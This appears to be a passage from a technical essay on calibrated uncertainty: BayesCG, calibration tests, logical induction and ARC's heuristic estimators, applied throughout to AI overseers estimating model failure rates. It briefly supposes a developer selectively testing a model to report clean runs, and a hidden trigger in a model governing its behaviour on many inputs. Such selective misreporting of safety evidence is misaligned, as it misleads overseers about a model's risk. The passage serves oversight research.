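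An underconfident interval that is 21,000 times too wide is almost useless. Cockayne and colleagues advise users of BayesCG to watch the residual when deciding when to stop, because users who relied on the posterior would keep computing long after the answer was good enough. The excess uncertainty can also spread to later computations. In a medical imaging example with 311 unknowns, they stopped the solver after 80 steps and passed its uncertainty on to the reconstructed image. The image's average standard deviation was eight times larger than with an exact solver. Some of this increase is correct, because the solver had not finished, but their calibration tests suggest that part of it is excess.

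### Attempts at repair

Fitting the scale of the prior to the data, as we did for the integral, doesn't solve the problem. Cockayne and colleagues tried this on 500 random test problems, and most versions of BayesCG remained badly calibrated. Calibration was better with a prior that favoured the kind of solution conjugate gradients finds quickly.

*BayesCG As An Uncertainty Aware Version of CG* (2020) developed that idea into what Reid and colleagues call the Krylov prior, which takes its covariance from the solver's own steps. Each conjugate gradient step reduces the squared error by a computable amount, and the current squared error equals the sum of the reductions from all remaining steps. Computing all of them would mean finishing the solve, so the practical version runs 50 extra steps and adds up only those reductions. The sum omits any error that would remain after the extra steps,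 so the last column of the table understates the squared error by 2% to 10%.

Even when the total is right, the posterior is calibrated only if the error lies in the directions where it puts its variance. Reid and colleagues checked this by dividing the error in each direction by the posterior's standard deviation in that direction, then squaring and adding the results. For the practical Krylov version, the sum should average 50, but it averaged between 194 and 375. The method was therefore overconfident, with errors two to three times too large for its posterior uncertainty.

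Another, deeper problem is that the Krylov prior is different for every solution, so there is no single population of problems to draw from. Reid and colleagues had to draw their test solutions from N(0, A⁻¹) instead, and they conclude that the method is not calibrated in the strict sense, even with all the steps included.

A 2025 paper by Hegde and colleagues cites two attempts to correct BayesCG. Vyas and colleagues used randomisation, and Hou and colleagues used conformal methods, which set the width of an interval from errors on comparable problems. Hegde and colleagues instead keep the calibrated methods and try to make them faster. They wrote software that generates a probabilistic version of a solver from its ordinary code, and applied it to a multigrid solver. Multigrid solvers converge faster by solving a coarse version of the problem and using the result to correct the fine one.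 The paper's calibration theorem doesn't cover BayesCG, because BayesCG's updates depend on the solution in a more complicated way.

Computation-aware Gaussian processes put such solvers to use. Fitting a Gaussian process to n observations means solving linear systems in the n×n matrix K, which is expensive for large n. A computation-aware version stops early and adds the solver's uncertainty to the usual posterior variance. Under the prior covariance K⁻¹, the solver's covariance after m steps has the form K⁻¹ − D_m, where D_m is a matrix we can compute without knowing K⁻¹. The total variance at a new point x is then

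$$\underbrace{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}}_{\text{limited data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{k}^\top (K^{-1} - D_m)\,\mathbf{k}}_{\text{limited computation}} \;=\; k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top D_m \mathbf{k}.$$

The uncomputed inverse cancels, and one error bar covers both missing observations and missing computation. The prior K⁻¹ is also natural here because it amounts to assuming that the observations came from the Gaussian process. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde et al., 2024) showed that a calibrated solver gives calibrated predictions and can work better in practice than BayesCG.

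### Testing calibration by simulation

We can use the experiment that defines strong calibration as an actual test when we can simulate enough problems. Reid and colleagues describe it as a game in which a player, Carol, receives the solver's distribution, the true solution and a random sample from the distribution. If she can't tell which vector is the true solution, the solver is calibrated.

Some procedures return only samples, so estimating the quantiles needed for this test takes a lot of computation. In their work on testing calibration, Cockayne and colleagues therefore also define weak calibration. A procedure is weakly calibrated if averaging its output distributions over the truths and data that the prior would generate gives back the prior. To test this, we draw one sample from each output distribution and check whether the samples look like draws from the prior.

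The "mirror Bayes" example shows how little this guarantees. Let θ have prior N(0, 1), and let y be θ plus independent N(0, 1) noise. The correct posterior is N(y/2, 1/2). Mirror Bayes flips the sign of y first and returns N(−y/2, 1/2), so for y = 2 its posterior mean is −1 instead of 1. Because the distribution of y is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign leaves the average posterior unchanged. That average is the prior, N(0, 1), so mirror Bayes passes the check even though its 95% intervals contain the true θ only 62% of the time.

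The weak test doesn't compare individual outputs with the truth. Suppose half the models in a population are dangerous, and an overseer gives each dangerous model a 10% probability of being dangerous and each safe model a 90% probability. The average probability is 50%, which matches the share of dangerous models, so this overseer would pass the test too.

The weak test is still useful for catching errors because it takes little computation. Cockayne and colleagues compared the tests on approximate Bayesian computation, a method that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data. They used a million runs for the weak test and ten thousand for the strong one, which needed a hundred samples per run. At the two loosest settings, the weak test detected miscalibration that the strong one missed.

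Simulations can take too much computation to run even hundreds of times. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (LeDuc, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. It counts how often the truth falls between successive intervals, such as outside the 50% interval but inside the 75% one. LeDuc tried it on a program that tracks a mass on a spring under the false assumption that the spring is linear. When the spring was moderately nonlinear, the test found strong evidence of miscalibration in 9% of trials with 20 runs, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. False alarms were very rare. The test can also be limited to detecting overconfidence, which suits safety work. With 20 runs, though, the result depends heavily on the test's prior.

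### Deciding what to inspect next

Cockayne and colleagues write that the conditioning in BayesCG is justified only if the directions don't depend on the solution. It is enough to meet the weaker condition that each choice depends only on results we have already conditioned on, or on a coin toss. The choice then adds no information, so the posterior is the same as if we had fixed the plan in advance. ProEval can satisfy this condition because it picks each test input using the model of the scores that it has already fitted. Conjugate gradients violates it by using all of b to choose a direction and then conditioning on a single number.

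A violation can also cause overconfidence. In the example with the identity matrix, suppose someone who has seen b picks 99 directions at right angles to it. Every result is zero, so the estimate stays at zero while the stated variance falls from 100 to 1. The solution is typically about 10 units from the estimate, or ten standard deviations. Conjugate gradients erred towards caution only because it searches in directions that reduce the error.

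Audits of AI models carry the same risk, although this is an inference that none of these papers discusses. Suppose a red team reads some transcripts, notices that a model behaves oddly when it uses tools, writes 50 prompts about tools and finds 10 failures. Treating these prompts as random inputs gives a failure rate of about 20%, which is probably far above the rate in ordinary use. A developer who had read the same transcripts could test everything except tools and report 50 clean runs, and anyone who saw only those results would be overconfident.

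In principle, the remedy is to condition on everything that influenced the choice, including the transcripts, but that requires a prior over the transcripts that safe and unsafe models produce. A more practical option is to use what the auditors notice to search for failures, and to estimate the failure rate from a separate random set of inputs. Like the random directions in the table, random inputs keep the estimate calibrated but make progress slow.

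## A distant digit of pi: probabilities for unproved mathematical facts

A Bayesian who conditioned on all of A and b would be certain of the solution to the linear system Ax = b before running any solver. Every mathematical question raises the same difficulty, even very simple ones.

Yuan (2016) uses the 10^100th digit of pi as an example in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The definition of pi determines this digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. Similarly, before trying any divisions, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. An overseer who has a model's weights is logically uncertain about its outputs.

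### Why 10% breaks the laws of probability

Let φ be the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument requires certainty that it is false. The only permitted probabilities are therefore 0 and 1, and we can't choose between them without finding the digit. This requirement to be certain of every consequence of what one knows is called logical omniscience.

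The usual defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument. It treats probabilities as prices for bets, which are irrational if a bookie could combine bets at those prices into a guaranteed loss for whoever set them. Suppose we sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, we lose 90 cents in every logically possible world, so by this standard our price was irrational. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that such a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that we don't.

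The overseer has the same problem, because any coherent probability that p exceeds one in a million must be 0 or 1. Bayesian quadrature avoids this problem only because it does not use the integrand's formula.

### Good, Hacking and Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, the rules of chess determine whether a position is winning, but a player's probability that it is winning changes as they analyse more lines of play.

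In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that something counts as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false. On his account, a guaranteed loss shows irrationality only if the person was in a position to foresee it, so selling the ticket for 10 cents is acceptable. When the person proves something new, some possibilities disappear and the probabilities have to change.

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gives an example of such a change in a comment on Yuan's post. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but you hadn't noticed that your formula implied it. If you had put a 10% probability on the formula being wrong but still passing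 this check, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a limited reasoner assign probabilities only to a restricted set of sentences, and respect only the logical relations that can be derived within that set. This makes the demands on the reasoner finite. Allowing more sentences or longer derivations makes them stricter.

These proposals permit 10% for the digit, but the relaxed rules of coherence alone would also permit 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that weakening the rules until someone finds a proof doesn't tell us which probabilities to hold in the meantime. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) instead lists requirements for a prior over sentences and proves that some priors satisfy all of them. One requirement is that belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as the reasoner confirms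 more and more of its instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then showed that no computable method can even approximate such a prior. Logical induction gives up that requirement and is computable.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept the Dutch book argument but limited the bookie's computing power.

The set-up starts with a deductive process that produces theorems day by day. By day n it has produced a finite set Dₙ, for example all theorems of standard arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. On day n, a market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays a dollar if φ is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%.

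A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders each day. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n. The orders can depend on every price so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with the prices.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with Dₙ under propositional logic, and calculate what the holdings are worth under each. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

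Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10. After that, each share bought for 50 cents is worth a dollar, so the trader's profits grow without limit and the market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process has established that exactly one of the ten claims about our digit is true, but their prices add up to 90 cents. Buying one share of each then guarantees a profit of 10 cents. If such gaps persisted, a trader could exploit them repeatedly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a logical inductor converge, as n grows, to a coherent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1.

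"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that produces such prices. It lists all the polynomial-time traders, caps each one's losses, and merges them into one trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. Because the merged trader contains a scaled-down copy of every trader, none of them can exploit the market.

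Such prices exist because the traders' orders change continuously with price. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would leave no stable price. A trader with continuous orders must shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

### Calibration and pseudorandom sequences

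The theorems concern an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, and so on. A program must be able to write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, though deciding whether φₙ is true may take far longer. The axioms must prove or refute each one. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 otherwise. To pick out part of the sequence, we use weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. The frequency of truth in that part, up to the nth sentence, is

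$$F_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

The calibration theorem applies to any two rational numbers a < b. Let wᵢ be 1 when the price of φᵢ on day i is well inside the interval from a to b and 0 when it is outside, with a narrow linear ramp at each edge. If these weights have an infinite sum and Fₙ converges, its limit lies between a and b. If Fₙ doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some point of that interval infinitely often. So about 80% of the sentences priced near 80% are true in the long run, provided that this frequency settles down.

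The proviso matters when the truth of many sentences depends on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which each cluster's sentences are all true or all false depending on a single unpredictable digit of pi. A probability of 50% is reasonable throughout. But each completed cluster contains about nine-tenths of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences rises to 90% or more after a true cluster and falls to 10% or less after a false one. The answers to an overseer's questions may be linked in the same way, since one hidden trigger in a model could decide its behaviour on a huge number of inputs.

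A further theorem covers some of these cases by requiring feedback. Suppose the weights pick out only days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, spaced so that a computation taking time of order f(n+1) can settle the sentence from day f(n). Then the weighted average difference between price and truth tends to zero, even if the frequency of truth never settles. (The function f must itself be easy to compute, and the weights must satisfy the condition described next.)

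The theorem on pseudorandom sequences is the one that applies to pi. It covers every weighting that a polynomial-time program can specify as a continuous function of the prices so far. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if Fₙ converges to p for all of these weightings, which means that none of them picks out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, converges to p.

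The proof constructs a trader. If the price kept falling below p − ε, the trader could buy on those days, and pseudorandomness ensures that the purchases would pay off at rate p, for an average profit of at least ε per share. To limit its risk, the trader holds at most one share's worth of undecided sentences, so it has to wait for old bets to settle, which can take a very long time when the digits are very distant.

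If the nth sentence were about the nth digit of pi, a polynomial-time trader could compute it, so Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow far faster than exponentially. Our digit is the 100th in the sequence of 10ⁿth digits, whose positions grow more slowly. Assuming that sequence is pseudorandom in the required sense, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10%, but the price on day 100 could still be anything.

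These results require no prior over mathematical truths. A logical inductor is calibrated on the actual truths of arithmetic, for any sequence of statements a fast program can write down, whereas correct Bayesian inference is calibrated on average over problems drawn from its prior. Garrabrant and colleagues add that calibration alone is weak, because a reasoner can cheat and raise the success rate of its other 80% predictions by assigning 80% probability to statements it knows are true.

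### What an overseer could use today

All of these theorems describe limits. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. For its first trillion days, a market could therefore assign a probability of 99.9% to every AI model being safe and still satisfy the criterion. The theorems about sequences also require infinitely many sentences, but a model with 100-bit inputs has only finitely many individual inputs to ask about.

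There is also no general way to compute how long prices take to converge. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 1 − ε if it were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. We could therefore test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for an ε and a day past its deadline on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. One search would always succeed, so we could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. This argument only rules out a bound that works for all sentences. There could still be a useful bound for a narrower class, such as questions about neural networks with finitely many inputs, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer one.

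"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm's running time "abysmal". To cap each trader's losses, for example, the algorithm has to find the worst case over all true/false labellings of the sentences that are consistent with the theorems so far. For 300 unrelated sentences, that means 2^300 labellings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Allowing only linear-time traders would make the market faster to run, but it would miss patterns that take more than linear time to detect.

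The algorithm also can't be directed at a chosen question. Corfield complained about this in a comment on Yuan's post, because he thought a mathematician's reasons for believing a particular conjecture were among the most interesting parts of the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if mathematicians have a fast procedure for making good guesses, a trader could use it, and the market's probabilities would have to become at least as accurate. That is encouraging about accuracy in the limit, but an overseer needs a good estimate for one model before deployment. Heuristic estimators are aimed at single questions of that kind. They are hypothetical algorithms that turn arguments about a given expression into a best guess of its value.

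Other work has pursued the same goal with different methods. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) also models fair bets on unproved statements using traders with limited computing power. He connects this to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which he says would inherently involve some subjectivity. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) notes that logical induction achieves omniscience only in the limit, and takes what it calls the opposite approach to assigning probabilities to first-order sentences.

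### A quick answer from a narrow prior

Garrabrant and colleagues regard probabilistic numerics as similar in spirit to their work. They note that it answers individual numerical questions, while a logical inductor assigns probabilities to every sentence in a language. They also concede that probabilistic integration is a practical tool and their logical inductor is not.

The digits of pi show what we gain and lose by choosing a narrow prior. This example doesn't come from these papers. Suppose we treat the digits as rolls of a ten-sided die with unknown bias, and consider all biases equally likely. Among the first 1,000 decimals of pi, 95 are sevens. The posterior probability that any later digit is a 7, including the 10^100th, is then 96/1010, or 9.5%. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, and the calculation also gives a standard deviation for the die's bias. The even prior on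 a model's failure rate p, updated on 1,000 clean runs, works the same way.

The same prior can be applied to 1/7, whose decimals repeat 142857 forever. After 1,000 digits it gives every later digit a 16.5% chance of being a 7, and with more data this approaches one in six. These probabilities are well calibrated, because one in six of the digits is a 7. But the prior ignores the order of the digits, so no amount of data will reveal the repetition. In a logical inductor, a trader that exploited the repetition would eventually force the price of each claim about a digit close to 0 or 1.

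## The permanent of a matrix: merging several partial arguments

A logical inductor finds good ways of guessing by testing them on a long sequence of earlier questions. A heuristic estimator would instead answer a single question from arguments about that question. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed the idea at ARC in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The estimator takes an expression Y and a set Π of formal arguments about Y, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). It doesn't search for arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't search for proofs.

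*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so a sensible estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument might be a calculation of one digit. Since 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876², the sixth digit of √101 is 5, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is the true value of Y, 78.

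The first calculation was correct, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from 78. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect this to happen with any estimator, because learning a fact about one part of a sum can move the estimate of the total away from its correct value.

Calculating some of the digits also doesn't change the estimates for the others. If the first five digits had all been 9, the estimate for each remaining digit would still be 4.5. With the ten-sided die that we used for pi, by contrast, every 7 we see raises the probability of later 7s. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the first kind of reasoning deductive and the second inductive. Monte Carlo sampling is inductive. They concede that a thousand random samples with the same result would be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because sampling can't overlook a consideration. They still want deductive estimates, partly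 because samples don't show why a circuit behaves as it does, and partly because sampling is slow for very small probabilities.

### The presumption of independence

A heuristic estimator needs a default for quantities that no argument has related to each other. Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the presumption of independence, which estimates the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y until an argument shows how X and Y are related.

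Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. For a random x up to N, each is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if we treat the two events as independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Further arguments can correct this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

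One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. Yet the same default gives the same figure for x and x + 1 both being prime, and implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu distinguish two sources of error, chance and defeasibility. Chance matters because a short range may contain more or fewer twin primes than expected. Defeasibility means that someone may notice a connection that changes the whole estimate. The probabilities from a heuristic argument account only for chance.

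The digit example shows the difference. We could also use the estimator to estimate (Y − 90)². If it treats the digits as independent, its estimate is 20 × 8.25 = 165, which gives a standard deviation of 12.8. The actual error was 12, so this error bar was about right. But it would have been just as wide if all twenty digits had been copies of one another, unless we had given the estimator an argument that they were.

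Fermat's last theorem shows how large a revision can be. If we treat sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes, the expected number of solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers grows without limit, though slowly, so the estimated probability that a solution exists is 100%. We should expect about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none, which has a probability of about 5% under this estimate. The explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A much more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability falls from 100% to 0%.

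For fourth powers, the same method gave a more stable answer. The first estimate of the probability of a solution was 2.8%, and four successive corrections moved it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. We could not have told from the first estimates for cubes and fourth powers which one would collapse. Christiano, Neyman and Xu say that their estimates "need not be calibrated". The structural estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for three independent conditions in ARC's toy example of a rare catastrophe has the same weakness.

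### Rules for a coherent estimator

Even if the estimates aren't calibrated, they should at least be consistent with one another. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties they want the estimates to have. Two of the six have held up well since.

Linearity means that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. An estimator that returns the midpoint of whatever bounds someone has proved violates this. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. The true sum is 1, because exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0. The presumption of independence gives each product 1/4, so the estimates add up to 1.

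Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate nonnegative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. In this sense, a heuristic estimator generalizes a proof checker.

The remaining properties are that the estimator returns the exact value of a constant, ignores irrelevant arguments, gives the same estimate when arguments are repeated or reordered, and applies the presumption of independence. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

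Linearity and respect for proofs aren't enough. Christiano and colleagues report that Neyman found a method based on linear programming that satisfies both when estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1. But its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument. The 2024 paper therefore proposes the further rule that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning. If we expect tomorrow's evidence to raise our estimate, we should raise it today. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a property called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

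$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

After the first digit, for example, the estimate of Y is 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second digit should also be 90.5.

This rule allows some bad estimators. Suppose an estimator treats the first digit d as typical of all twenty and returns 20d. Before the calculation, the expected value of 20d is 90, so the rule holds. But anyone who knows d can predict the error. If d is 9 the estimate is 180, while the sum will be 94.5 on average, and if d is 0 the estimate is 0, while the sum will be 85.5 on average. A second property, error orthogonality, excludes this:

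$$G\Big(\big(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\Big|\, \Pi_2\Big) = 0 \quad \text{for all } \Pi_1, \Pi_2 \subseteq \Pi.$$

Suppose we estimate two quantities, X and Y, and the estimate of X uses some of the same arguments as the estimate of Y. The error in the estimate of Y should then have no expected correlation with the estimate of X. Otherwise, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

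The Gaussian process posteriors we used for integrals have both properties automatically, because both are provable for conditional expectations. A heuristic estimator has no underlying probability distribution to guarantee them, so its designer has to build them in.

A designer could satisfy iterated estimation by cheating. The program could check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′), which wouldn't improve any other estimate. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this trick still works if the estimator must also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. The two properties are also hard to design an estimator from. Even the simplest equation that follows from them involves the estimator's own code, so we can't use them to work out what it should return for a simple expression.

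### Accuracy over a population of problems

To avoid estimates of estimates, Christiano and colleagues try replacing the outer G with an average over a population 𝒫 of expressions. The true values then determine whether the errors are predictable. Let f(Y) be an estimator and let X be a predictor, meaning a number that we can compute from the expression. The estimator is X-accurate over 𝒫 if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

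If X is the constant 1, this requires the average error to be zero. If X is f itself, it requires the errors to be unrelated, on average, to the size of the estimate, which the paper calls self-accuracy. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is accurate for each of them. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and let the estimator be 3c₂. The error is 2c₁, which averages zero and is unrelated to the estimate. But the average of the error times c₁ is 2, so the estimator isn't c₁-accurate.

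Linear regression shows how to fix this. Among all estimators of the form f + cX, the one with the smallest average squared error has

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)X]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}.$$

An estimator is X-accurate exactly when this c is zero, so that adding any nonzero multiple of X would make it worse. In the example, c is 2, and adding 2c₁ gives Y exactly. With several predictors, the least-squares combination is the only linear combination that is multiaccurate for all of them.

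Accuracy is related to calibration, though the paper doesn't compare them. We can call an estimator calibrated in its averages if, among the problems where it returns v, the true values average v. Such an estimator has zero average error and is self-accurate, but an estimator can have both properties without being calibrated in its averages. For example, an estimator that returns −1, 0 and 1 equally often, when the true values are −2, 2 and 0 respectively, has both properties but is wrong every time. An estimator that always returns the population's average also has both, much as a procedure that always returns its prior is strongly calibrated. Neither property concerns the width of an interval.

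Multiaccuracy is more demanding because it requires the estimator to use the information in the predictors. In a summary of the paper, ARC describes it as a test of completeness as well as consistency. If one argument supplies the predictor X₁ and another supplies X₂, the errors of the estimate based on both must be unrelated to either predictor. Multiaccuracy is therefore a rule for merging arguments. Christiano and colleagues tried it on two problems, and it failed in a different way on each.

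### Merging partial sums

Sums are easy for a heuristic estimator, because linearity tells it what to do. Products are harder, and one of the simplest hard cases is the average of a product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ of jointly normal variables with mean zero and known covariances. Leon Isserlis found a formula for it in 1918. For four variables it is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] = \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23},$$

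where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 ways, and no efficient method of adding up all the terms is known for large n.

Some parts of the sum are easy to compute. If we divide 20 variables into five groups of four and allow only pairs within a group, we get five brackets with three terms each, and their product covers 3⁵ = 243 of the pairings at once. A different grouping gives another partial sum, and each partial sum can serve as a heuristic argument about the total.

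Suppose we have two such partial sums with m terms each. If they have no terms in common, we should add them. If they are identical, we should count them once. For the population in which all the covariances are independent standard normal draws, Christiano and colleagues show that the average product of two partial sums equals the number of terms they share. If that number is k, the regression formula gives each sum a weight of

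$$\frac{m}{m+k},$$

which is 1 when k is zero and 1/2 when k equals m. To merge the two arguments accurately, we therefore have to count their overlap.

Christiano and colleagues prove that this count can be extremely hard. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. They build two partial sums from any such problem. The terms of the first correspond to the possible assignments, and the terms of the second correspond to ways of satisfying each condition separately, without requiring a variable to have the same value in different conditions. The terms that appear in both sums are exactly the assignments that satisfy every condition. Anyone who could always compute the merging weights could therefore count the solutions of any 3SAT problem, which is at least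 as hard as deciding whether there are any. Computer scientists call such counting problems #P-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

The proof covers only linear merges, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method of any kind gives an estimator that is accurate for both sums and for itself. They also try requiring only approximate accuracy. The overlap between two sums can then be estimated by drawing random terms from one and checking how many belong to the other. This works well unless the predictors are nearly redundant. If two enormous sums differ by a single term, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with n. A more stable form of regression would probably avoid this, but they believe it would lose self-accuracy.

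The theorem is only limited evidence against accuracy. It shows that no efficient method can handle every pair of partial sums, unless a class of problems widely believed to be hard turns out to be easy. But the pairs in the proof are artificial, so we can't infer from the theorem how hard it is to count the overlap between arguments that a researcher would actually propose.

### Three estimates of a permanent

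The second problem is the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. The determinant uses the same products but gives some of them a minus sign. It is easy to compute, but the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

For a 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates for an n×n matrix, each of which presumes that some choices are independent:

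$$E_{\text{row}} = \frac{n!}{n^n}\prod_i (\text{sum of row } i), \quad E_{\text{col}} = \frac{n!}{n^n}\prod_j (\text{sum of column } j), \quad E_{\text{ms}} = \frac{n!}{n^{2n}}\,(\text{sum of all entries})^n.$$

The row estimate uses the average product of one randomly chosen entry from each row, without requiring the entries to be in different columns. In our example, that average is 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25. The permanent is a sum of 2! = 2 products, so the estimate is 2 × 5.25 = 10.5. The column estimate does the same with columns and gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The matrix-sum estimate allows each entry to come from anywhere in the matrix, so it uses the overall average of 2.5 twice and gives 2 × 2.5² = 12.5.

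There is a natural way to merge these when no entry is negative. We start with 12.5. Requiring the entries to come from different rows changes this to 10.5, which is a factor of 0.84. Requiring different columns changes it to 12, a factor of 0.96. If we presume that the two corrections are independent, we can apply both, which gives

$$\frac{E_{\text{row}}\,E_{\text{col}}}{E_{\text{ms}}} = 12.5 \times 0.84 \times 0.96 = 10.08.$$

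This is closer to the true value of 10 than any of the three separate estimates.

Multiaccuracy requires a different merge. For 2×2 matrices with independent standard normal entries, the least-squares combination is E_row + E_col − E_ms + 0.5. The table compares the two merges on our matrix and three others.

| Rows of the matrix | True permanent | Row | Column | Matrix sum | Multiplicative merge | Regression merge |
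|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 10.08 | 10.5 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (4, 0), (0, 4) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| (1, 2), (−3, 0) | −6 | −4.5 | −2 | 0 | undefined | −6 |

The regression merge estimates the second matrix's permanent as −1.5, but the permanent can't be negative because all the entries are zero or positive. Christiano and colleagues emphasize this problem. It would be less serious if adding an argument that the entries are nonnegative could correct the estimate, but they found no natural way to add one while keeping the estimator accurate. One artificial solution would return a fixed constant for every nonnegative matrix, but that would discard the row and column estimates, even though the multiplicative merge works well on these matrices.

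The multiplicative merge is also undefined for the last matrix, whose entries add up to zero. For the third matrix it gives half the true value, because none of the three arguments accounts for the two 4s being in different rows and columns. It isn't accurate even for matrices of zeros and ones, because its average error isn't zero, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural population for which it would be.

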